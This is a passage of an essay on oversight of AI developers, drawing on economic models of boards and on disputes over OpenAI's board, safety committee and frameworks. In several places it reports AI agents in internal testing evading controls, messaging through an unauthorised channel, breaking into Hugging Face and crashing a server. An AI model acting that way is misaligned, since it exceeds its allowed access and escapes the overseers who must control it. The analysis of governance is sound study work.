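Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a board and its managers have to choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first and at least one would turn out very badly, so neither side wants to choose blindly. Each side can investigate, and the more effort it makes, the more likely it is to learn how every project would turn out. If its investigation fails, it learns nothing.

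The managers then recommend the project that suits them best. If the board's own investigation has succeeded, it picks its own favourite, whatever the managers recommend. If the board has learned nothing, it does best to approve the managers' proposal, because their favourite will probably suit it reasonably well, while a project chosen at random could be a disaster. Suppose the board's investigations succeed one time in five and the managers' nine times in ten. Although the board has the right to overrule the managers every time, it makes the real choice only 20 per cent of the time, and the managers make it 72 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8 per cent, nobody knows enough to go ahead.

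A board loses real authority when it has too many matters to examine, when a decision is urgent, or when several superiors must all agree before anyone can intervene. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it as it stands.

Investigating harder gives the board more control, but managers who expect to be overruled have less reason to find out which project is best, so the board may end up with fewer good proposals. This problem does not arise where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, and closer watching makes people behave better. In AI safety, checking whether a company ran a required test is like checking for embezzlement, but deciding which safeguards an unfamiliar model needs is more like choosing between projects, and for that a committee depends on engineers who are willing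 to investigate.

The case for rubber-stamping also assumes that the managers' preferred project won't harm the board's interests. Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that the result changes if one of the projects would harm those interests and the managers can prove their claims. An uninformed board can then withhold approval until the managers show that their proposal isn't the harmful one. A safety committee is usually in this situation, since a release that suits the company could endanger the public. If it doesn't understand a proposal, it therefore has good reason to refuse approval until it sees evidence.

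### Why a chief executive may tell a stricter board less

Making a passive board stricter can backfire, as Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira explained in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and it needs information to do either. A chief executive who tells the directors about a problem gets better advice, but also gives the directors grounds to interfere. The advice is worth that risk if the board is friendly, but with a strict board the chief executive has more to lose by being candid and may keep quiet. Shareholders can then be better off with a friendlier board, because a strict one would be monitoring with too little information.

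Aghion and Tirole reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, a manager can make the board's investigation easier by sharing what they already know. If the board then learns the facts, it chooses its own favourite project, which gives the manager only a fraction of the benefit they would get from their own favourite. If the board stays ignorant, the manager gets the full benefit, provided they have found out which project to recommend. Sharing therefore benefits the manager only if that fraction is greater than their chance of being well informed. For example, a manager who knows the facts nine times in ten gains by helping the board only if the board's choice gives them more than nine tenths of the benefit of their own. So the specialists who understand a technology best may have the least to gain from explaining it to their overseers.

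Economists have often found this pattern in research on boards, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Do board committees hinder decision-making?*. Inside directors can safely share bad news with outside directors when insiders have the final say, but may withhold it when outsiders do.

The models leave out other reasons people share information: the law requires it, or they think it is right. The theory of friendly boards also depends on the chief executive wanting advice. A safety committee whose main power is to delay releases has little to offer in return for candour, unless its members know enough about AI to give useful advice.

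Friendly ties between directors and managers can also weaken oversight. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, describes a study by Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim of large American companies between 1996 and 2005. Hwang and Kim looked for directors who counted as independent under the usual rules but shared a background with the chief executive, such as the same university in the same years, military service or the same home region. They focused on audit committees, which check a company's accounts, because managers sometimes manipulate earnings to increase their bonuses. Where at least one member of an otherwise independent audit committee had such ties, the chief executive's bonus was on average $734,000 higher, in a sample where the average bonus was $2.6 million. Tung points out that the study did not account for some other social influences on boards. It also measured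 pay and not what the directors heard, so friendly directors may have been better informed and still have objected less.

The trade-off between strictness and candour is sharpest when the chief executive is the board's only good source of information. A later model, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024), predicts less friendly boards where directors can easily get information on their own. Those directors don't have to be lenient for the chief executive to be candid with them.

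### Vague reports without lies

Managers who do report to the board can still leave it poorly informed. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed person reporting to a decision-maker whose interests differ slightly from their own. The informed person faces no penalty for what they say, and the decision-maker cannot check it. They found that the informed person divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the proof that such outcomes exist and confirmed the theorem.

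Suppose a manager reports to the board on the safety of a new AI model, measured by a single number from 0 (too dangerous to release) to 1 (safe to release without restrictions). Before testing, every value is equally likely. The manager learns the number, but the board does not. The board then decides how permissive to be on the same scale. It wants its decision to match the number, while the manager wants a decision 0.05 higher. For both, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the decision they wanted, so large misses are much worse than small ones.

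Exact reporting soon breaks down. If the board took the manager's figures at face value, a manager who knew the true value was 0.60 would report 0.65 to get the decision the manager wanted. The board would learn to subtract 0.05, the manager would respond by adding 0.10, and so on until the figures meant nothing.

Broad categories are more reliable. The most informative arrangement possible with this difference in preferences has three messages. Heller (2026) calculates the ranges in *Cheap talk and strategic communication*. The wording of the messages here is only illustrative.

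| Manager's message | Range of true values | Width of range | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Serious concerns" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Some concerns" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| "No major concerns" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The board assumes the model is in the middle of whichever range the manager reports. A manager whose model is at 0.30 wants a decision of 0.35. If the manager reports "some concerns", the board chooses 0.30. Reporting "no major concerns" would lead the board to choose 0.73, which is far too permissive even for the manager, so the manager truthfully reports "some concerns".

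Each cut-off has to fall where the manager would be equally happy to send either of two messages. At a true value of 0.467, for example, the manager wants a decision of 0.517, halfway between 0.30 and 0.733. For this to hold at every cut-off, each range must be wider than the one below it by 0.2, which is four times the difference in preferences. Four ranges would not fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the others would need 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1.

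The most reassuring message is therefore also the vaguest. When the board hears that there are no major concerns, it cannot tell a model that is barely half safe from one that is perfectly safe. If the true value is 0.50, the manager truthfully reports no major concerns and the board settles on 0.73, though the manager wanted only 0.55. An exact report would have led to a better decision for both of them.

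The further apart the two sides are, the less the board can learn. With a difference of 0.01, the manager can send up to seven distinct messages. With a difference of 0.2, there are only two, divided at 0.1, so the manager raises the alarm only about the most dangerous tenth of models. At 0.25 or more, the manager's reports convey nothing. These figures describe the most informative outcomes possible. Another stable outcome, called babbling, always exists, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024). In it, the messages carry no information and the listener has no reason to attend to them.

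The same example helps explain why sensible directors defer to managers. With three messages, the board's average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it hears nothing. If the board let the manager decide, every decision would be too permissive by 0.05, a squared error of only 0.0025. The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that, in examples like this, letting the manager decide is better than relying on the manager's reports whenever those reports can convey any information. But a board worried about rare catastrophes should not accept two assumptions behind this comparison, that an overcautious decision is just as bad as an equally reckless one and that the board knows how biased the manager is.

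Real reports usually have more consequences than talk in the model. A manager caught deceiving the board can lose their job, and directors can ask for the test results. Directors who understand the results can also treat a missing result as bad news, which gives managers a reason to share it. This works only if the directors know about the test.

### Outside directors and the cost of information

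When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, eleven of its fourteen directors counted as independent. American lawmakers and stock exchanges still responded to the scandals of those years by requiring more independent directors, which gave economists an unusual chance to test whether such directors help.

That is usually hard to measure because companies choose their own boards. A company in trouble may bring in outsiders to reassure investors, and the outsiders then appear to have caused the trouble. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) avoided much of this problem by studying changes that companies were required to make. Between 1999 and 2003, new rules required public companies to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors, and then boards with an independent majority. Duchin and colleagues compared companies that did not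 meet these requirements in 2000 with companies that already did, and followed both groups until 2005.

They also estimated how hard each company was for outsiders to understand, using the number of financial analysts who forecast its earnings, how much those analysts disagreed, and how wrong their forecasts were. Across all the companies, adding outside directors made no significant difference to performance, but this average combined opposite effects in different kinds of company. The table gives the changes that went with a 10 per cent increase in the proportion of independent directors, as Tung reports them.

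| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies easiest to understand | Quarter of companies hardest to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Market value relative to the cost of replacing the assets | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual share return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

Outside directors helped only where information was easy to get. Their expertise did not explain the difference. Duchin and colleagues accounted for whether directors had financial training, held academic posts or ran other companies, and none of these had a significant effect on performance. Before the rules changed, the companies hardest to understand had slightly fewer independent directors, which suggests that companies had some sense of the problem.

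Tung raises two doubts about the measure of information. Directors see much more than analysts, so a company that analysts find hard to understand may be clear enough to its board. Managers can also influence how well analysts understand the company, for instance by giving more or less earnings guidance, so the measure may partly reflect how the company is run.

AI developers would probably count as hard to understand, since few outsiders could interpret their test results and logs. But the study measured financial performance, and what benefits shareholders may not improve safety. It is not evidence that outside directors make an AI company more dangerous, or that insiders would be better at checking themselves. It does weaken the case that adding independent directors is enough to improve oversight. On this evidence, a developer that appoints another outsider should also give its directors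 an easier way to get information.

### What OpenAI's board did not know

In 2022 and 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole organisation and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman sat on the board, along with two other co-founders who worked at the company and several outsiders. Two of the outsiders, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, later said the board had repeatedly found things out late.

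The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that OpenAI had not told the board in advance, and that the directors learned of the launch on Twitter. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, built on a model closely related to ones that customers could already use, and few people there expected it to become famous, so managers may not have thought the board needed to know.

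*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, adds three cases. In one, the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which meant that its profits would not go to OpenAI's investors. Altman said that he did not benefit from it. No director would have needed technical knowledge to understand who owned the fund, but someone had to think of asking.

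The other two cases concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI that reviewed the release of powerful models. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, then the company's most advanced model. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. Either he knew about the test and left out something they would certainly have wanted to hear, or the safety board, which was set up to control such tests, had failed to keep even the chief executive informed.

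Several of those involved testified in spring 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. In a recorded deposition shown to the jury, McCauley said that the nonprofit structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had come to have "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She accused him of lying and resisting oversight, and said that others in the company had begun to copy his dishonesty.

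Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist and a director, testified that he had spent months collecting evidence of what he called a pattern of deception, although he later voted for Altman's return. Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that directors and executives also described alleged dishonesty towards senior staff, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers drew on testimony from Murati, Toner and Sutskever when they cross-examined Altman. Altman answered that he was an honest and trustworthy businessman. He said there had been "misunderstandings" with the board, and added, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

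The statement about GPT-4 is the hardest to explain as an ordinary gap in reporting. Economic models of silence and vagueness do not cover it because, if the account is right, Altman told the directors something definite and untrue. He may have believed it, for example because a colleague told him that all the approvals had come through, or because he confused features under review with features already approved. Distinguishing a mistake from a lie would require knowing what he had seen of the joint body's decisions before he spoke.

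McCauley's case rests on the pattern more than on any one incident. The surprises tended to spare management an awkward discussion, which random slips would be unlikely to do. But a busy chief executive can produce the same pattern honestly, by leaving out whatever seems likely to cause needless trouble. The list of incidents is also selective, since Toner, Murati and Sutskever began documenting Altman's conduct after they had come to doubt him and had no reason to record the occasions when he kept the board properly informed. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the jury could reach a verdict without deciding whether he had deceived the directors.

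On either account, the directors had too few ways to check what Altman told them. Toner found the discrepancy when she looked into the GPT-4 approvals, and a record of approvals is among the easiest things for a director to check. The board could have received such records routinely. Instead, its picture of Altman came to depend on executives who were willing to go behind his back. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, testified that a board should not tolerate incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. The directors eventually dismissed Altman, though he was back within days. But until they had another source, they could not have known that their information was incomplete.

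### What the Safety and Security Committee can find out

The members of the SSC are part-time directors who also depend on the company for information. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people for grant-making and general operations. The Foundation had not appointed a chief executive either. OpenAI may have staff for this work whom it has not announced, or company employees may do the committee's research, in which case the committee still learns about management's decisions from people who work for management.

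In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, according to Not For Private Gain. A part-time committee could not read all that, and would need someone to choose and interpret the important parts. Whoever does that has much of what Aghion and Tirole call the committee's "real authority".

The best evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who also testified in *Musk v. Altman*. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models. On many other occasions, it had delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

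The delays over data may matter more than the formal requests. A committee can make managers supply evidence by declining to finish a review until it arrives, much as an uninformed board can in Aghion and Tirole's footnote. The managers want to release the model, so they have a strong reason to answer quickly. The committee doesn't have to understand the technology as well as they do if it can recognise an inadequate answer.

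OpenAI has not published the dates of the delays Kolter described, the reasons for them, or how many models went through without a delay. The lack of resistance he reported could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. Not For Private Gain calls for the company to disclose when and how the committee used its powers, how much money, staff and access to technology it has, and how it learned of each safety incident.

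Withholding approval also works only when the company needs approval. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and a test can begin without a release review. Unless the committee's loosely defined right of approval extends to internal testing, it had no approval to withhold in June. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation into the incident.

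## Unclear mandates and disputed triggers

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the SSC's right of approval extended to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A mandate can be unclear about which subjects a body covers, what triggers its review, who has the final say, or which of two documents governs. When people are unsure which subjects a body covers, they tend to leave a problem to someone else. If they disagree about a trigger, each can sincerely believe that they followed the rule. A decision may stand only until somebody challenges it if the final say is unclear. Where two documents overlap, each side can cite the one that suits it.

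### What counts as "safety and security"

The phrase "safety and security" defines the scope of both the SSC's right of approval and the directors' duty to consider only the mission. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI could easily show what the phrase covers by publishing the relevant contract clauses. The Foundation's board also set out the SSC's authority in a written resolution, which the coalition wants OpenAI to release.

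Some decisions clearly qualify, such as releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Others are harder to classify. Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which could count as an ordinary sale or as a decision about how the military will use powerful models. The coalition also mentions a rumour that Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2026, used a technique that made it smarter and cheaper but harder to monitor. An engineer might regard choosing such a technique as routine research, while a safety specialist might consider it the most important safety decision of the year.

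The agreements don't make clear whether the SSC can block internal testing. They give it the job of overseeing safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and development presumably includes testing, but overseeing practices is a weaker right than approving individual actions. On 4 July 2026 the escaped agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. On a broad reading of the agreements, resuming them was an action relating to security that the committee could have refused, but on a narrow reading it was routine engineering work that the committee had no right to block.

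Almost everything an AI developer does affects safety or security somehow, so under the broad reading a part-time committee would have to approve almost everything, and would soon lose its real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, to the managers. The unpublished contract may already draw a sensible line, in which case the committee knows its own mandate and only the public doesn't. An engineer deciding whether to refer something upwards also needs to know where the line is.

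### When a review becomes compulsory

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle much longer documents. According to Keach Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati that the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft whose earlier approvals had also caused a dispute. Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, who denied saying that. Sutskever included the episode in his case against Altman. Altman may have misunderstood a lawyer's remark, or he may have invented the advice to avoid a delay.

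Either way, the question he claimed the lawyers had answered was open to dispute, because GPT-4 Turbo was arguably an update to a model that the joint board had already reviewed, and arguably a new product with new abilities. If the rule had required a review of every model that customers could buy under a new name, Murati could have applied it herself without relying on anyone's report of legal advice. The releases covered by OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework include incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. The aim is sensible, but someone has to measure the gain before anyone knows whether the framework requires the full set of measurements. NASA's engineers had a similar problem when they needed evidence of damage to get the photographs that would have shown it.

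Google and its critics disagreed about what counted as a public release. In 2023 Google and other developers promised the White House that they would publish reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope". On 25 March 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and labelled it "experimental". Within days, anyone could use it for free. Google published the model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, about three weeks after the launch. Critics took the promise to cover any release to the public. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told the news site TechCrunch that experimental releases were a limited way to gather feedback, and that Google would publish the card when the model became generally available. She added that Google had already tested the model for safety.

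Her distinction is much less convincing for a model that was open to everybody than it would be for a trial with a few thousand volunteers. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking similar promises it had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Whichever side was right, Google chose the model's label, and under Google's interpretation its duty began when the label changed. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act leaves some room for the same argument, because its definition of deploying a model excludes giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate it.

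The most closely argued dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the framework's required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that nobody intended. The California act, in force since January, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the group also alleged that OpenAI had broken state law.

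The argument was over one row of a table in OpenAI's framework. For models with High cyber capability, the required measures include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The neighbouring column describes the risk that, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could make it impossible for OpenAI to manage any other risk. Long-range autonomy is, roughly, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

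The critics read the requirement literally, as demanding the safeguards for any model with High cyber capability, whether or not it has long-range autonomy. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had intended the safeguards only for models with both capabilities. It also said its tests had not found long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

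The text favors the critics' reading, though OpenAI's has some support, since the sentence about autonomy gives the only reason in the cyber row for wanting protection against the model itself. But the autonomy condition appears in the row's description of a risk, not in its requirement. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI already proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any category, so the cyber row would add little if it applied only to such models.

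Even on OpenAI's reading, the outcome depended on the company's own judgement about autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test, and relied on substitute tests and expert opinion, including the SAG's. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker model had already topped rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had no firm proof that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High level in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. It did not take the same precaution with autonomy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes this practice as something the company has done "out of an abundance of caution", wording that leaves it free to decide case by case.

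OpenAI explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. When an explanation first appears on launch day, readers can't tell whether it records what the drafters always meant or what the company found convenient at the time. A dated note from when OpenAI wrote the rule would have been much better evidence. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the alleged breach of California law only as something that "some have claimed".

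### Who has the final say

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework splits decision rights within a single process. The SAG "reviews and approves" threat models, which describe how an AI capability could lead to severe harm, but it can only make recommendations about safeguards. A member who remembers approving the threat model could easily assume that the group had also approved the safeguards.

It is hard to say how far Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can prevail against the shareholders. When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it said that a special class of shares, Class T, would give the trustees power over board seats, extending to a majority of the board within four years. The company would also have to notify the trustees before certain actions that could significantly change it. In April 2026 the Trust selected Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, as a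 director, which gave Trust-selected directors a majority of the board.

That majority can replace the chief executive, but the trustees cannot order Anthropic to delay a model. Directors elected by the Trust owe the same duties as the others. Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether safeguards were good enough, then informed the board and the Trust before going ahead. The board approved changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust, but a duty to consult leaves open what happens if the trustees object.

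A sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can also alter the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under "failsafe" provisions described in Anthropic's announcement. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that outsiders could not judge the arrangement without knowing the size of that supermajority, which Anthropic had not announced. If the threshold were low enough, the largest investors could abolish the Trust if it acted against their interests.

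The same week, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told *Time* that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and would not count towards any such supermajority. That removed the most obvious danger, but other shareholders could still combine. The failsafe also has a reasonable purpose. Anthropic itself called the arrangement an experiment, and without the failsafe nobody could correct a handful of trustees with no stake in the company if they turned out to be wrong.

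Stein-Perlman's criticism was about secrecy more than vagueness, since a threshold can be exact without being public. The trustees and directors could look it up, so it need not have confused them. But they could not learn from any document how the shareholders would use their power. A trustee who expects the shareholders to vote against the Trust in a crisis may avoid provoking one, and the Trust would then lose influence without a vote. The board majority makes this less likely, since the trustees can now act through directors already in office.

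### Two frameworks for the same models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, it described the older document as "the foundation" of its approach and the new one as applying the relevant parts to particular legal duties. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the old. The new document is weaker in some respects and stronger in others.

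| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
| Main categories of risk | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
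| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases, for risks from evading oversight |
| Highest level of capability | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit halt to development; no release while the remaining risk is too high |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI undertakes to work with them, under certain conditions | OpenAI "may" consult them |
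| Consequence of a breach | Mainly a broken promise | Penalties under California law |

An AI-assisted cyberattack that killed 200 people would fall below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm but well above the newer legal framework's. The legal framework is stricter in that respect, and it also covers manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not track. Not For Private Gain's criticism is strongest on unreleased models and on the duty to stop. It somewhat exaggerates the difference in outside testing, because the Preparedness Framework's commitment applies only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants deeper tests and suitable outside testers are available.

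It can be hard to tell what the newer framework covers, as with the models that attacked Hugging Face. They were in internal testing, which the framework mostly excludes. However, it covers internal models "in some cases", and the reason it gives is evasion of controls, which these models had done. OpenAI does not explain which cases it means.

The documents also do not specify which prevails if they conflict. The newer one, the legal framework, describes them as "together" setting out OpenAI's practices, and refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how the company decides on releases. If management skipped a step in that appendix, a regulator could argue that OpenAI had breached the legal framework, since the framework relies on the appendix. OpenAI could respond that the appendix was only background information.

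The duty to stop caused a similar difficulty with OpenAI's Astra model. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capability, the level at which the Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed training, announced protective measures such as isolated testing environments and extra monitoring, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before it had revised the framework. If a list in an announcement counts as specifying safeguards, OpenAI can say it met the condition. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising measures it should have written down beforehand. The legal framework describes the capability almost identically but does not require a halt, so an official enforcing only that document would have had a much weaker basis for objecting.

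### Who owned the work

Documents can assign a task to a team that is later reorganized or disbanded. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, OpenAI divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

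OpenAI denied the *Financial Times* report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. As Constantin notes, the two sides agree that different senior people are now responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether this arrangement is still a team.

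Some of OpenAI's rules need a person who can consider several risks together. On OpenAI's own reading, for example, the disputed cyber rule requires someone to combine a finding about cyber capability with a finding about long-range autonomy, which is not among the three areas the spokesperson listed. Jain may well do this or have assigned it to someone. OpenAI's legal framework also names a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, but the spokesperson's statement did not mention that post. A sensible reorganisation can still leave a duty attached to a job title whose meaning has changed.

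The other ownership dispute began when OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had invited to examine the incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's first statement, which accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

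A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered with an open letter to the SSC, the SAG and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They contend that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They say Korbak tried to follow the policies as they then stood, and that close contact with METR was necessary to build trust. Korbak, who wrote that "talking to METR was my job", says OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR.

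Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and discussed the work with board members and top executives. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three of them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. All three also deny leaking information about Astra to the press.

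OpenAI rejected this account, saying that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

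The accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. OpenAI may have had a clear general rule about confidential information while still working out what its staff could share with an outside investigator. Someone in Korbak's position could then break the general rule by doing what the job seemed to require. The letter supports this possibility but doesn't prove it. It cites "norms" and the approval of senior colleagues but quotes no written rule that permitted the sharing. Messages between Balesni and his managers could show whether he had their agreement. OpenAI could publish the policies and their effective dates without revealing anything private about the three.

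Wang's case, by contrast, does not seem to depend on an unclear rule. She says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's e-mail for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to Korbak and colleagues, reported it to the executive within minutes. Any disagreement from OpenAI is presumably about what she did.

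The three researchers asked OpenAI to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". Clear rules would be useful regardless of who is right about the dismissals, because employees who cannot tell what they may share with an evaluator have good reason to share less. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their removal as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened, and METR began its embedded assessment in November. The protocols for that work cover what evaluators may publish, but engineers also need to know what they may tell evaluators.

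The three raised the question of the SSC's mandate again when they wrote to it. They argue that their dismissal bears directly on safety, but OpenAI could reasonably regard it as a staffing matter for management. Whether the committee had any right to approve or review the dismissal depends on the same undefined phrase.

### Why mandates are vague, and what precision costs

Negotiators who cannot agree on an exact boundary can often settle on vague wording. OpenAI wanted to keep control of its business, the attorneys general wanted a nonprofit body to control safety, and both could accept the phrase "safety and security". A detailed list might have taken months longer to negotiate. One side can also choose vagueness deliberately. In its legal framework, OpenAI says that its older Preparedness Framework does not depend on fixed legal thresholds of computing power because the company wants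 that document to reflect changing practice and advance the science of managing severe risks.

Drafters also cannot foresee every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but people can disagree about roller skates or toy cars because nobody considered them when writing it. It is similarly unclear whether OpenAI's rule on "large-scale internal deployment" covers the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The agents worked on a large scale inside the company, but a test is not obviously a deployment.

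Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) argues that a precise rule takes more effort to write, while a vague standard takes more effort each time somebody applies it. Precision therefore suits decisions that recur often, and a general standard is better for rare and varied ones. By that reasoning, an AI developer should have exact triggers for model releases, which happen many times a year, and broader ones for strange events in testing. Kaplow was thinking mainly of law, where a court can eventually interpret a vague standard, but inside a company the first person to interpret it is often the one who wants to go ahead.

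Precise rules also have gaps. California's act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which leaves little room for argument but excludes a dangerous model trained with slightly fewer. People also adjust their behaviour to stay below exact thresholds. In France, many labour regulations start to apply when a company has 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that companies with 49 employees are far more common than companies with 50.

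Precise rules can even weaken an overseer. *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions* (Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley, 2002) examines 515 cases, described by 253 auditors, in which clients had tried to manipulate their reported earnings. Where the accounting standard was precise, managers tended to design transactions to satisfy it exactly, and auditors were less likely to make them correct the accounts. The auditors believed that the clients were manipulating the figures, but found it harder to object when the client had met the letter of the rule. The auditors all worked for one firm and may have recalled cases selectively, so the study is better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens.

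A mandate can list the events that always require a review and also let any committee member call in other matters. The list covers routine cases without argument, and the power to call matters in covers some cases that nobody foresaw. But members can call in only matters they have heard about.

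## Warnings that do not reach the people who can act

If each of the five steps from noticing a problem to carrying out a decision works nine times in ten, about four warnings in ten lead to no action.

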